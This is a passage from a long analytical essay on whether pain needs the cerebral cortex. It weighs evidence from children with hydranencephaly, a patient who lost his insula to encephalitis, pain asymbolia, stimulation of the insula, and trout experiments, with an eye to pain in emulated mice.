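Movement problems can't fully explain this result. These children typically have severe ones, like those of cerebral palsy, and only about a quarter reach for objects, so most may be unable to rub a sore knee. But the question also counted turning towards the part that hurt, and 86% of caregivers said that their child turned towards sounds. A child who can turn towards a voice has at least some of the control needed to turn towards a sore arm.

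Poor eyesight may account for part of the difference. Only 31% of caregivers said without qualification that their child could see, and a child who sees badly has little reason to look at an injury. The children may also not know where the pain is. Thill (2023), in *The fetal pain paradox*, notes that a very immature nervous system localises injury poorly, so a jab in the foot might feel as if it affected the whole leg. Children who never develop a somatosensory cortex might continue to localise injuries this poorly.

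The low figure is still hard for Merker's theory to explain. In his theory, the superior colliculus turns the animal towards whatever matters most, which should include a painful injury. Even decerebrate rats lick the place where a needle went in. Either the human brainstem is worse than a rat's at directing responses to an injury, or the children's disabilities hide its ability to do so.

We can't tell from this whether the children suffer. A person with a bad stomach ache may have only a vague idea of where it is. If the children feel pain but can't locate it, they would cry without rubbing anything, as their caregivers describe. But they would do the same if the crying were a reflex. The 9% figure is therefore stronger evidence against detailed, located pain than against unpleasant pain.

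### Who answered, and what they could judge

The caregivers were volunteers from a support group. Families with responsive children may have been more likely to join the group, stay in it and fill in a long questionnaire. Twenty-nine of the children had died, so their caregivers answered from memory. Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative, but a survey of families was unlikely to include people like a woman they mention, who lived in an institution and looked vegetative.

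A sample that favours responsive children is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what most children with hydranencephaly are like. It matters less for whether pain needs a cortex, because one child who clearly had no working cortex and clearly felt pain would show that it doesn't. But the survey included no brain scans, so we can't tell from it how much cortex each child had. If the most responsive children are the ones with the most cortex left, the sample also favours those who tell us least about life without a cortex.

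Caregivers might also see more in a child's behaviour than is there. Aleman and Merker answer that caregivers had many chances to exaggerate and didn't take them. They could easily have recalled one occasion when their child touched a sore place, yet 91% said they had never seen it. Most also said that their child didn't give hugs or kisses or understand speech. They described hearing as far better than sight, which fits the anatomy of the condition, although few of them would have known that.

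I find this persuasive as far as it goes.

Caregivers who admit that a child never rubs a sore leg are probably truthful about the crying as well. But they could still be wrong about what the crying means, and the survey provides no way to check their interpretation.

A doctor who doesn't know the child might do no better. When 75 caregivers described how their child distinguished strangers from familiar people, 60% of the answers mentioned stillness, avoidance or distress. One girl either screamed at a stranger's touch or withdrew as if asleep. Researchers could avoid both problems by filming children at home during injections they already need and having observers score the films without knowing when the needle went in.

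### Whether the surviving cortex could explain it

Merker's main reply to the objection about surviving cortex is that these children's abilities don't match the cortex they have left. Hydranencephaly often spares some visual cortex and hardly ever spares the auditory cortex, yet the children hear well and see badly. If the remaining cortex explained their abilities, the reverse would be true.

The evidence from hearing supports this argument strongly, because the children respond to sounds and recognise voices with little or no auditory cortex. The evidence from sight is weaker, because hydranencephaly often damages the optic nerve, so a child might see badly even if the visual cortex worked perfectly. Neither is evidence about pain, since a strip of working cingulate cortex might contribute to how unpleasant an injury feels even though it would do nothing for hearing.

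A case from 1926 avoids this difficulty. The neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl born without cerebral hemispheres and examined her brain under the microscope after she died. According to Merker, she had no neural tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus didn't work, yet she smiled in a recognisably human way. So the human brainstem can produce a smile by itself. It is hard to establish whether she felt any pleasure when she smiled, just as it is hard to establish whether a child like her feels pain when she cries.

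### What a cry can show

Babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the forebrain, also smile, cry, startle and reject unpleasant food. In a comment on the philosophy blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex*, Nigel Pedersen attributes all of this to a "vegetative brain" and says he thinks such babies are clearly not conscious. Key and colleagues cite a much older observation that children who lack even a midbrain still show many of these responses.

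Aleman and Merker's best evidence that the crying isn't a simple reflex is that it depends on who is there. One child went quiet when family members picked her up and cried when strangers even touched her. A reflex triggered by touch alone wouldn't do that, so these children must have learned something about particular people. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* recounts Smith's argument that the same behaviour shows the children have experiences, even though they lack the usual ability to think about those experiences or act on them. Michel would presumably answer that a brain can learn to recognise a voice unconsciously.

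The evidence about strangers also doesn't necessarily apply to pain. A child might cry at strangers because she is distressed and cry at a needle by reflex, or the other way round. It would help to know whether children with hydranencephaly learn from being hurt. If a child who got regular injections began to cry at the sound of the nurse's trolley, the crying would at least depend on a memory of what usually followed.

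Aleman and Merker also point to episodes in which the child stares blankly and stops responding. Sixty percent of caregivers had seen them, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". The episodes resemble absence seizures, which briefly interrupt consciousness in other children, and Aleman and Merker argue that consciousness is the only thing the child could be coming back to. But a seizure that interrupted unconscious responses would look the same from outside. Establishing that these were absence seizures would also take recordings of the brain's electrical activity, not just caregivers' descriptions.

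The blog post proposes a different test, which is to look for REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. One mother had often noticed her eight-year-old daughter's eyes moving rapidly in her sleep. We wouldn't learn much from this test, because the pons can generate the eye movements and limpness of REM sleep without the forebrain.

### Fetuses and the same problem

The dispute over fetal pain is about how to interpret responses that appear before the cortex is connected. After about 23 or 24 weeks of gestation, fibres from the thalamus reach the cortical plate, which becomes most of the mature cortex. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and its British counterpart hold that a fetus can't feel pain before 24 or 25 weeks and probably can't before 28. Thill thinks a fetus can feel pain earlier, partly because much younger fetuses react to injury. Gitau and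 colleagues (2001), whose results she reviews, found that a needle through the fetus's trunk raised one stress hormone from 18 weeks and another from 20. A needle in the umbilical cord, which has no nerves, had no such effect.

Thill argues that the pathways for pain must be in place before the cortex is connected, because the signs of pain look the same before and after. But if the signs don't change when the cortex comes into use, we can't use them to tell what the cortex contributes, including the feeling of pain if the cortex produces it. Opioids blunt the hormonal response, but they would do that whether they relieved pain or only dampened nociception.

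A fetus is also a poor example of a brain without a cortex. Thill's preferred explanation gives a large role to the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the cortical plate that receives fibres from the thalamus from about 12 weeks. Since the subplate is part of the developing cortex, pain that depended on it would show only that a mature cortex is unnecessary. Children with hydranencephaly are a better test of whether subcortical structures are enough for pain.

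Doctors have good reason to give these children pain relief even before we know whether they feel pain, because withholding it from a child who can suffer is a far worse mistake than giving it to one who can't. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on infants who were paralysed but had no pain relief, because researchers had concluded from studies of brain development that infants couldn't feel pain. Merker reports that parents of children with hydranencephaly still met with surprise when they asked for pain relief during invasive procedures. *Congenitally decorticate childrens potential and rights* argues that classifying these children as vegetative has had serious consequences for their well-being.

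### A brainstem that never had a cortex

Even if these children do feel pain, and their surviving cortex plays no part in it, an ordinary adult's brainstem might not be able to produce pain alone. A child with hydranencephaly lost most of the cortex months before birth, while the rest of the brain was still forming, so structures below the cortex may have taken on work they don't normally do.

Diana Wrisley, an engineer whose granddaughter had hydranencephaly, raised this possibility in a letter to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, which *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex* reproduces. She wrote that there must be a difference between losing established connections and "never having these paths". She was defending the view that her granddaughter was conscious. But if the girl could be conscious only because her brainstem had reorganised itself, we can learn little from her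 experience about brainstems that developed normally.

Critics of the subcortical view also point out that a young brain can adapt well. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor has claimed that hydranencephaly disproves all current theories of consciousness because they all place it in the cortex, but theories like Merker's do not. Mind Matters (2026), a site sympathetic to Egnor, reports that the Yale neuroscientist Steven Novella responded by stressing this adaptability. Shewmon and his colleagues had already suggested that the brainstem and nearby structures might have adapted in this way.

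Research on vision gives some support to the idea that the brainstem could take over feeling when the cortex is lost early. *Plasticity of the visual system after early* (2010) reports that early damage to the visual system leads to more extensive rewiring than later damage does. People with early damage also seem to have a stronger sense that something is present in their blind field, so early rewiring may affect what a person experiences as well as what they can do. But much of that rewiring involves other visual areas of the cortex, which a child with hydranencephaly has mostly lost, so these findings don't show that a brainstem can acquire the ability to feel.

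Merker thinks no special adaptation is needed, because the children do roughly what he would expect of an ordinary brainstem. Kolb and Whishaw's decorticated rats partly support him, since those that lost their cortex as adults did about as well as those that lost it in infancy. But rats depend less on their cortex than people do, and a newborn rat is already past the stage at which hydranencephaly usually occurs.

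Merker thinks adults fare so much worse after massive cortical damage because it disrupts brainstem circuits that are used to cortical input. This doesn't apply to these children, whose brainstems never came to depend on that input. Both sides can therefore agree that the children's brainstems differ from an injured adult's, but Merker thinks the adult's has stopped working properly, while his critics think the child's has gained something extra. Comparing the wiring of the parabrachial nucleus and hypothalamus in children who died with hydranencephaly and in other children might show who is closer to right.

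An emulated adult mouse would have a brainstem that developed alongside a cortex. If the children feel pain only because their brains reorganised, silencing the mouse's cortex could still end its pain. If Merker is right, suddenly silencing the cortex might disrupt the brainstem and leave the mouse unresponsive for a while, but an experimenter could restore the missing signals artificially, which might also restore the capacity for pain.

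## Whether adults still feel pain when cortical pain areas are lost

Adults who lose the insula to a stroke or a virus are the closest human parallel to an emulated mouse whose cortical pain areas are inactive. Their brains developed normally, so they avoid the question of rewiring before birth that complicates the evidence from hydranencephaly. Many of them can also put a hand in iced water and tell a researcher how strong the pain is and how much it bothers them.

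Brain scans had led many researchers to expect that such patients would suffer less. But a region can respond to a painful stimulus without producing the pain. Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* describes a study in which researchers gave pinpricks to four healthy volunteers and two people born unable to feel pain. The "pain matrix", as researchers often call the cortical pain areas and the thalamus, responded similarly in both groups. Tor Wager, a neuroscientist then at the University of Colorado, objected that the study hadn't isolated the part of the response that tracks pain in the volunteers. He still thinks some patterns of activity within the matrix are specific to pain.

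Tim Salomons, who led the study, thinks the most dangerous use of brain imaging would be to rule out that somebody is in pain. An experimenter would be doing this if she concluded from low activity in an emulated mouse's insula that the mouse was comfortable.

### Roger and the iced water

A man known as Roger caught herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that destroys brain tissue, when he was 28. Across both hemispheres, he lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. The surviving fragment of insula appears to have no working connection to the rest of his brain. According to Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain*, he also lost most of his medial prefrontal cortex.

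*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the patient's response to pain when he was 55. He had severe amnesia and could not smell or taste, but his intelligence, language and attention were in the normal range. He understood the difference between how much something hurts and how much it bothers him. He pricked his finger for blood tests because he had diabetes, and told an interviewer, "It's painful, but I have to do it."

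On four separate days, Roger put one hand in water at 33 °C and then in circulating water at 0 °C, testing each hand twice. A curtain hid the tanks, and nobody told him which one came next. He continuously rated either the intensity or the unpleasantness of the pain with a slider. The researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because he had amnesia.

He rated the warm water at or near zero. He rated the cold water 10 out of 10 in three tests and 8.7 in the fourth. In the cold water he shouted, his heart rate rose, and he took his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. A specialist scored silent videos of his face without knowing which tank he was in, and saw signs of pain about 36% of the time in cold water and never in warm water.

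These results strongly suggest that Roger feels pain. The evidence that he feels *more* pain than other people is weaker, because the healthy men he was compared with came from an earlier study and were 29 years old on average. Feinstein and colleagues raise the possibility that he does, and think the regions he lost may normally help control pain.

His times also fell from day to day, from 151 seconds to 107, 54 and 37. Four numbers in random order will be descending one time in 24, so this may be chance. If it isn't, Roger was becoming more sensitive to the cold or learning to expect it, despite having no amygdala and hardly any ability to form new memories.

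Roger kept the primary somatosensory cortex on both sides, the secondary somatosensory cortex on the left, and a strip of cortex just above the left anterior cingulate. His thalamus and brainstem were largely intact. Feinstein and colleagues tried to use brain scans to find out which of these regions produced his pain, but he couldn't keep still while in pain.

They also point out that his brain had 27 years to reorganise. In their view, this doesn't weaken the conclusion that the lost regions are unnecessary, because people who lose the primary visual cortex don't recover ordinary sight in the same way. They are right about whether a brain can ever feel pain without an insula. But Roger's case doesn't show what happens in the first second after the insula is silenced, which is what an experimenter working on an emulated mouse wants to know.

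The same virus had completely destroyed the insula on both sides in another patient. Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel reported in 2013 that this patient's feelings were intact, although Feinstein and colleagues describe the evidence about pain as anecdotal. The Damasios suggested that feelings arise first in the brainstem and that the cortex then represents them again. The patient's intact feelings are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with feelings arising in the somatosensory cortex.

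### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

Some people with cortical damage recognise pain but don't mind it, a condition neurologists call pain asymbolia. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but was indifferent to being hurt, and who also self-injured. Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, count about 30 reported cases since then. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that the damage disconnects the secondary somatosensory cortex from the amygdala, so the patient still perceives the injury but has no emotional response to it.

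Asymbolia is a problem for the view that the cortex only locates and describes pain, while the unpleasantness arises lower in the brain. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six cases after strokes on one side of the brain. All six patients had damage to the insula, and in one the damage was confined to the back of the insula and the parietal operculum, the fold of cortex that covers it. In most of the others the damage extended into surrounding areas, so the insula may not have been responsible. According to Feinstein and colleagues, nobody has since replicated the finding that insular damage causes asymbolia.

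Geschwind's explanation doesn't easily account for Roger, who has no amygdala for the somatosensory cortex to connect to but was still greatly bothered by the cold water. Timing may explain why he differs from Berthier's patients. Berthier tested them soon after their strokes, when their brains had had little time to adjust. An emulated mouse would be in a similar position just after an experimenter silenced its insula. It might be indifferent to a burn at first and then start to suffer as its remaining circuits adapted, if the emulation includes the necessary plasticity.

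Surgeons have tried to produce this indifference by making small lesions in or near the anterior cingulate of people with untreatable pain. Devor (2016), in *Where is pain in the brain?*, reports that some of these patients say their pain hurts as much as ever but they no longer care. The early studies lacked proper control groups. In a later study, most patients still had significant pain after a year and described their improvement as mild. Feinstein and colleagues found only two studies that measured a patient's response to painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both the patient rated the heat or cold as more intense and more unpleasant than before.

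Larger lesions that include the anterior cingulate on both sides can leave people wholly indifferent to pain. But these patients usually have akinetic mutism, so they are awake but hardly move or speak. Someone who doesn't ask for water when thirsty may also not complain of a burn, even if it hurts.

People can also find a painful stimulus unpleasant without being able to identify the sensation. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex on the right. When they aimed a painful laser at his left hand, he felt something unpleasant that he wanted to avoid, somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He couldn't describe the sensation and rejected every word they suggested, including "hot", "burning" and "pain".

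A child with hydranencephaly who cries when hurt but never touches the place might feel something like this. The man's case also suggests that silencing the somatosensory cortex would be one of the worst ways to block pain in an emulated mouse. The mouse might stop attending to its burnt paw, which would look like relief, and still feel awful. But the man's insula, anterior cingulate and entire left hemisphere were still working, so his case doesn't show that the unpleasantness came from below the cortex.

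### How often stimulating the cortex hurts

Devor's case against the cortex also depends on the effects of stimulating it. Patients are often awake while surgeons stimulate their cortex to plan an epilepsy operation. Stimulating the visual cortex nearly always makes them see light or simple patterns, but stimulating a cortical pain area hardly ever hurts. In *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007), Devor claimed that stimulating these pain areas doesn't produce pain at all. By 2016 he allowed some exceptions in the insula, where he put the rate of pain at about 10%.

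The rates vary a good deal with electrode position. Bergeron and colleagues summarise two of the main studies, one by Laure Mazzola's group and one by Afif Afif's. The largest recent study is a Stanford preprint, *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Where the electrodes were | How often stimulation hurt |
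|---|---|---|
| Penfield and Rasmussen, as cited by Devor | Many parts of the cortex | About 1% of sites |
| Mazzola and colleagues (2012) | Many parts of the cortex, in 164 patients | 60 of 4,160 sites (1.4%) |
| Afif and colleagues (2010) | Insula, in 25 patients | 8 of 83 responses (10%), not counting stimulations that had no effect |
| Parvizi and colleagues | Insula, in 50 patients | 56 of 342 pairs of electrodes (16%), counting pain, heat or both |

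The first two figures make pain look rarer than it is, because most of the cortex has no special connection with pain. Electrodes scattered across the whole cortex wouldn't often make people see light either. Devor replies that a large fraction of Penfield's sites were in pain areas. But in Mazzola's study, the sites where stimulation caused pain were concentrated in the inner part of the secondary somatosensory cortex and the upper back part of the insula, which is buried in a deep fold.

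Parvizi and colleagues counted a sensation only if sham stimulation didn't produce it, repeating the stimulation did, and a stronger current made it stronger. Pain and heat came mainly from stimulating the same upper back part of the insula. About 70% of the sites there produced a sensation, but at some of them it was warmth or tingling without pain. Even in this region, stimulation causes pain much less reliably than stimulating the visual cortex makes people see light, but it does so far too often to dismiss as an anomaly. The neurosurgeon Mitchel Berger told Devor that in more than 175 operations on insular tumours he had never seen stimulation of the insula cause pain, but he hadn't mapped all of those patients, and Parvizi's group was looking for pain systematically.

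Devor suspects that when stimulating the insula causes pain, the signal has spread to structures below the cortex. The Stanford results make it unlikely that current leaking into deep tissue explains the pain, because painful sites didn't need a stronger current than others, and in some patients the sensation changed abruptly between neighbouring electrodes. Signals could still travel down nerve fibres, since the insula connects to several brainstem nuclei. Subcortical stimulation, which Devor uses for comparison, causes pain more reliably but also sends signals up to the cortex, so it is similarly unclear where that pain arises.

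Stimulating the back of the insula never made anyone anxious, even when the pain was clearly unpleasant. Stimulating sites further forward caused anxiety in five patients. If an emulated mouse's insula is arranged in the same way, silencing the part most closely tied to pain would leave the part tied to anxiety active.

### Painful seizures

A seizure stimulates the cortex more crudely, and it often begins with an aura, a sensation that the patient notices before any other symptom. Devor argues that if the cortex produced pain, auras would often be painful, but they very rarely are. Seizures also spread, so he doesn't think painful auras are rare because pain needs several areas to be active at once.

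The rarity partly reflects where seizures start. *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy*, a literature review, describes a series of 82 patients with epilepsy of the parietal lobe, which contains the somatosensory cortex. Of the 52 whose seizures began with a bodily sensation, 13 (a quarter) described pain. These patients had epilepsy severe enough for surgery, and pain may be less common in milder cases.

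Jean Isnard and colleagues reported the most telling single case, a patient with a small malformation at the back of the right insula who had attacks of intense burning over the left side of the body, with screaming. Electrodes showed that each attack began with fast activity in the back of the insula, the parietal operculum and the middle of the cingulate cortex, while 14 other recorded regions were not involved. Stimulating the back of the insula brought on a similar pain, and the attacks stopped after surgeons destroyed the malformation with heat. Abnormal activity in a small piece of cortex can therefore start severe pain. It is harder to say whether the cortex produced the pain on its own, because none of the electrodes could show what the brainstem did with the signals it received.

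The same group also observed four adults who behaved as if they were in pain during seizures largely confined to the back of the insula and the operculum. They were alert and responsive but reported no pain. The seizures may have interfered with their ability to notice or report what they felt. Still, these cases are some of the best human evidence that a convincing display of pain can occur without any pain, and they support caution in inferring pain from the crying of children with hydranencephaly or the squealing of decerebrate rats.

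### The cortex that remains

Strokes in the pain matrix almost never leave people unable to feel pain, and some cause chronic pain instead. Devor uses this to answer the objection that pain may need a delicate pattern of activity across the cortex, which a crude electrode can't reproduce. If it did, he says, damage should disrupt the pattern easily, and these strokes should often abolish pain. Surgeons also used to remove the strip of somatosensory cortex that represents a painful limb, but they stopped because the relief was temporary at best.

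The argument is good, but it leaves out the possibility that any three of the five parts of Key's "dynamic core" for pain, active together in the right way, are enough for pain. The five parts are two somatosensory areas and the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and insular cortex. If any three were enough, stimulating one part would rarely hurt, and destroying one or two wouldn't stop the pain. Roger lost nearly all of the insula and anterior cingulate and some of the prefrontal and secondary somatosensory cortex, so three of the five parts still had intact tissue. Ploner's patient had damage to both somatosensory areas, but only on one side. Key hasn't proposed such a rule, and it may well be false, but the lesions described so far can't rule it out.

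To exclude this possibility, a patient would have to lose all five parts on both sides and still say that something hurt. Such a patient is unlikely to appear, because anyone with that much damage would probably be unable to speak or to understand the question. The verbal reports that make adults more informative than rats would therefore probably be missing in the cases needed to settle the dispute. Every patient who can report pain has a good deal of working cortex, so a defender of the cortical view can always attribute the pain to that.

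However, this defence requires abandoning the claim that pain becomes unpleasant in the insula and the anterior cingulate, at least in a brain that has had time to adapt. Both sides should then expect that an emulated mouse could suffer without these areas. They disagree about whether silencing the rest of the cortex would help prevent this suffering.

### Silencing the anterior cingulate in rodents

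Researchers can damage one region of a rat's brain much more precisely than a virus or a stroke does. When Johansen and colleagues destroyed neurons in the front part of the anterior cingulate, the rats reacted to formalin in the paw much as before, but they were less inclined to avoid the compartment where they had received it. Likewise, in 2004 LaGraize and colleagues found that damaging the anterior cingulate in rats with an injured nerve didn't change how sensitive their paws were to touch, but the rats made less effort to get away from the touch.

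Many pain researchers conclude that the anterior cingulate makes pain unpleasant. But the rats might have found the pain just as bad and been worse at learning where it happened or at responding to it. Roger lost this region and still rated cold water as extremely unpleasant, which favours the second explanation to the extent that findings in a man apply to rats.

Newer methods let researchers silence the anterior cingulate temporarily, which is closer to what an experimenter would do in an emulation. In *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, Perez, Mineur and colleagues at Yale (2025) studied mice that had become tolerant to an opioid in one setting but not in others. Silencing the anterior cingulate restored the drug's effect in the setting where it had stopped working, which shows that the region adjusts how well a painkiller works.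 Silencing it did not change how mice that had received no opioid reacted to heat, but this is weak evidence about whether heat still felt bad, because reactions to heat don't need a forebrain.

The anterior cingulate can also relieve pain by itself. When a mouse expects relief, neurons that run from the front of its anterior cingulate to the pons become more active and reduce its pain, much as a placebo does in people. Blocking these neurons lowers the mouse's pain threshold. Silencing the whole anterior cingulate would silence them too, and could make the mouse's pain worse. Losing such neurons might be part of why Roger found iced water so hard to bear.

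Gregory Corder's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, which also works on the anterior cingulate, has tried to copy what morphine does instead of shutting down a region. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) describes the work, which appeared in Nature in January. The team imaged how morphine changed the activity of neurons that track pain, and trained an AI system to estimate a mouse's pain from its natural behaviour. They then designed a gene therapy that targets the same circuits as morphine. Switching it on gave the mice lasting relief without dulling normal sensation or engaging the brain's reward pathways.

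This is about as close as anyone has come to the selective painkiller an experimenter would want for an emulated mouse. But the claim of relief depends on the AI system's reading of behaviour, which could be wrong. A system that gave most weight to licking would have scored Vierck's rats as worse off on a low dose of morphine. And if the therapy works by making the forebrain suppress the brainstem's responses, a mouse could look comfortable while still in some pain.

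### When losing more cortex does less harm

These experiments seem at odds with the ones on decorticate rats. A rat that loses only its anterior cingulate makes less effort to avoid pain, but Kolb and Whishaw's rats, which had lost the neocortex, quickly learned to avoid an object that had shocked them. It would be surprising if a rat needed its anterior cingulate to mind pain, but no longer needed it once the rest of the cortex was gone too.

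The most mundane explanation is that the tests differed. Avoiding an object that gave a painful shock is simpler than learning which compartment is associated with a sore paw. Nobody seems to have given decorticate rats and rats with cingulate damage the same test, so the puzzle may only reflect the difference between the tests.

If the effect is real, Sprague's cats suggest an explanation. Their first injury left one part of the brain inhibiting another, and a second injury partly removed that inhibition. Something similar could happen with pain. The frontal cortex helps control what a rat does, and it normally gets information about injury from the anterior cingulate and insula. Without that information, it may keep directing the rat's behavior as if there were no injury, overriding midbrain signals that would make the rat move away. Removing the frontal cortex too would end the override,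 so the midbrain could make the rat move away.

Researchers could test this by silencing the rest of the cortex in rats that had stopped avoiding pain after cingulate damage. If the rats began to avoid pain again, the first injury must have hidden the avoidance without destroying whatever drives it. For an emulation, the worry is that a mouse with a silenced cingulate would walk calmly across a hot plate because its frontal cortex received wrong information, while structures below the cortex still registered the burn in full.

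A similar puzzle appears in human patients. One of Berthier's patients became indifferent to pain after a small stroke on one side of the brain, while Roger, who lost far more tissue on both sides, shouted when his hand went into cold water. The difference may be because Roger had years to recover, or because a small lesion creates an imbalance that a large one removes.

### What would change Michel's mind

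Freeman and Michel want to study the question by stimulating deep brain structures in people who can report what they feel. They describe the method, with two colleagues, in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025). A device outside the head focuses sound waves on a small target inside the brain. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *new tool could tell us how consciousness works*, the method reaches deeper than magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull, and with finer resolution. Freeman hopes it will help locate the circuits that generate pain.

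*Sonication of the Anterior Thalamus With MRI-Guided Transcranial Focused Ultrasound* reports a double-blind trial in which ultrasound aimed at the front of the thalamus altered healthy volunteers' pain thresholds, compared with sham treatment. The volunteers' cortex was intact and connected to the thalamus, so the trial doesn't show which of the two produced the pain.

To get the result that Michel told Scientific American would astonish him, researchers would need a different kind of volunteer, someone who has lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage and regains it while the ultrasound is on. Such people are hard to find, for the same reasons that Roger's case is so striking. Ploner's patient could no longer feel the quality or location of pain but still felt its unpleasantness. Bergeron and colleagues mention five people whose strokes in the back of the insula and the operculum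 impaired their sense of heat and pain. But all five also had chronic pain from the stroke, so it would be hard to tell what the ultrasound had added.

A person with lasting asymbolia might be the best candidate. Researchers could stimulate her parabrachial nucleus or periaqueductal grey while pricking her hand, and ask whether the prick had begun to bother her. They would need sham sessions, and recordings from her remaining cortex to see whether it responded before she began to mind the prick. If she began to mind it while her cortex showed no change, Michel would have little basis for attributing the suffering to her cortex. She would also have to consent to the experiment, knowing that a positive result would mean she suffered.

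## Whether fish feel pain without a cortex

The evidence from rats, children and stroke patients comes from brains that lost some or all of their cortex, so the effects of the damage are hard to separate from what the rest of the brain can normally do. Studies of healthy fish avoid this problem because fish never had a layered cortex. A healthy trout has nociceptors, a brainstem, a thalamus and a hypothalamus. It also has a pallium, which Key describes as five broad clusters of cells without layers.

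*The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* cites experiments in which pricking trout and goldfish with a pin produced responses in the spinal cord, the cerebellum, the tectum (the fish counterpart of the superior colliculus) and the telencephalon, which includes the pallium. If fish feel pain, the structures they share with a decorticate mouse might produce it, or the pallium might serve the function that the cortex serves in mammals. People who cite fish as proof that the brainstem is enough for pain often overlook the second possibility.

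### Trout with acid in their lips

Much of the modern argument about fish pain goes back to experiments by Lynne Sneddon, a biologist then at the Roslin Institute in Scotland. In *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) looked for nociceptors in the skin of rainbow trout and then observed how the fish responded to irritants. They injected acetic acid, bee venom or saline into the lips of some trout and only handled others. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* reports that all the fish breathed faster and stopped feeding for a while, but that both effects lasted longer after acid or venom. Fish in those two groups also rocked from side to side on their pectoral fins while resting on the gravel, and the acid group rubbed their lips on the gravel and the tank walls.

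Sneddon (2003) added morphine in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*. She trained 25 trout to come to a feeding ring when a light went on, then divided them into five groups of five. She anaesthetised each fish for the injection or handling, gave it half an hour to recover, and watched it in 15-minute sessions until it ate.

| | Acid | Acid and morphine | Saline, morphine alone or handling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
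| Rocking, times a minute | 0.53 | 0.02 | None |
| Lip rubbing, times a minute | 0.80 | 0.09 | None |
| Gill beats a minute (about 52 beforehand) | 93 | About 67 | About 67 |
| Minutes before eating | About 170 | About 80 | About 80 |

Sneddon concluded that rocking and rubbing are too complex to be reflexes and that trout can probably perceive pain.

The groups were small, and some of the published numbers look wrong. The reported tests comparing each fish with itself have seven degrees of freedom, which would require eight fish in a group. The morphine dose works out at 3 grams per kilogram of fish, hundreds of times the usual dose for a rat, so it may be a misprint. A huge dose might have quietened the fish by sedating them, but trout given morphine without acid swam and fed normally, so the morphine seems to have acted specifically on the response to the acid.

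Acid also made trout less wary of unfamiliar objects than they normally are, as if the irritation had taken up their attention. In *Novel Object Test*, acid-injected trout that also got morphine moved away from a new object and breathed faster, much as control fish did.

Sneddon reported in 2011 that zebrafish preferred an enriched chamber to a barren one, even after an injection of acid or saline under the skin. When she dissolved a painkiller in the barren chamber's water, the fish injected with acid began spending time there, while those injected with saline stayed in the enriched chamber. The drug evidently wasn't attractive in itself, and the injured fish gave up time in the chamber they preferred, apparently for relief.

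A simpler explanation is that the fish swim restlessly while their skin stings and settle down once the water numbs them, so they end up in the barren chamber without choosing it. Woodlice collect in damp places in much the same way, by slowing down there. Researchers could test this by removing the drug and seeing whether injured fish went back to the barren chamber to look for it.

### How Rose and Key explain the results

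In *A critique of the paper*, a point-by-point reply to the first trout experiment, James Rose objects that Sneddon and her colleagues count any behaviour more complex than a reflex as a sign of pain. He says people with extensive damage to the cerebral hemispheres are unconscious but can still grimace, cry out and struggle when hurt, and that people having a night terror scream and sweat in deep sleep. Both examples are open to doubt, because whether people with that kind of brain damage feel anything is part of the dispute, and some adults who wake from a night terror remember being frightened.

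Rose is more persuasive about the details. He calculates that, for fish of this size, the injection was like injecting 100 millilitres of liquid into a person's lip. Yet the trout swam as much as before, did not hide, and ate again in less than three hours. He suggests they rocked because the toxins made it hard to stay upright, and breathed faster because some of the irritant reached their gills. He also asks why the venom group didn't rub their lips if rubbing relieves pain, and why a fish that avoids food to protect a sore mouth would scrape that mouth on gravel.

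The last objection is weak, since a person with toothache may refuse to chew and still press on the jaw. Sneddon found that morphine almost stopped the rocking and brought breathing down to the level of the controls. This counts against his explanations of the rocking and breathing, because morphine shouldn't have had these effects if the fish had been poisoned or had irritated gills. But it could have had them by weakening nociceptive signals. Key points out that painkillers can act in the spinal cord, the brainstem or the telencephalon, and that nobody had established where morphine acts in fish. The morphine results link the trout's behaviour to nociception, but they don't show that the trout felt anything.

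Rose and Sneddon also disagree about whether fish learn to avoid hooks. Rose says many anglers have caught the same fish several times within minutes. Sneddon cites experiments from 1970 in which carp became harder to catch after being hooked once, and pike also learned to avoid hooks. Both could be true, because a hungry fish may take a risk it has learned to avoid at other times.

Key's best evidence comes from escape responses. A zebrafish embryo twitches when touched at about 21 hours after fertilisation, before it has a distinct telencephalon. Slightly older fish still swim away from a touch after researchers sever the spinal cord from the brain. Key also rejects stress hormones as a measure of pain, because a fish's cortisol doesn't rise steadily as the stimulus gets worse and can fall when several stressors act at once.

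Key's argument from injured fins is less convincing. He reasons that an animal in pain would protect the injury while it healed, but fish swim steadily against a current after losing part or all of the tail fin, and fish with fin rot eat and swim as usual. A fish that has to swim to hold its position can't easily rest its tail, even if it hurts, whereas Sneddon's trout were able to stop using their mouths and did so.

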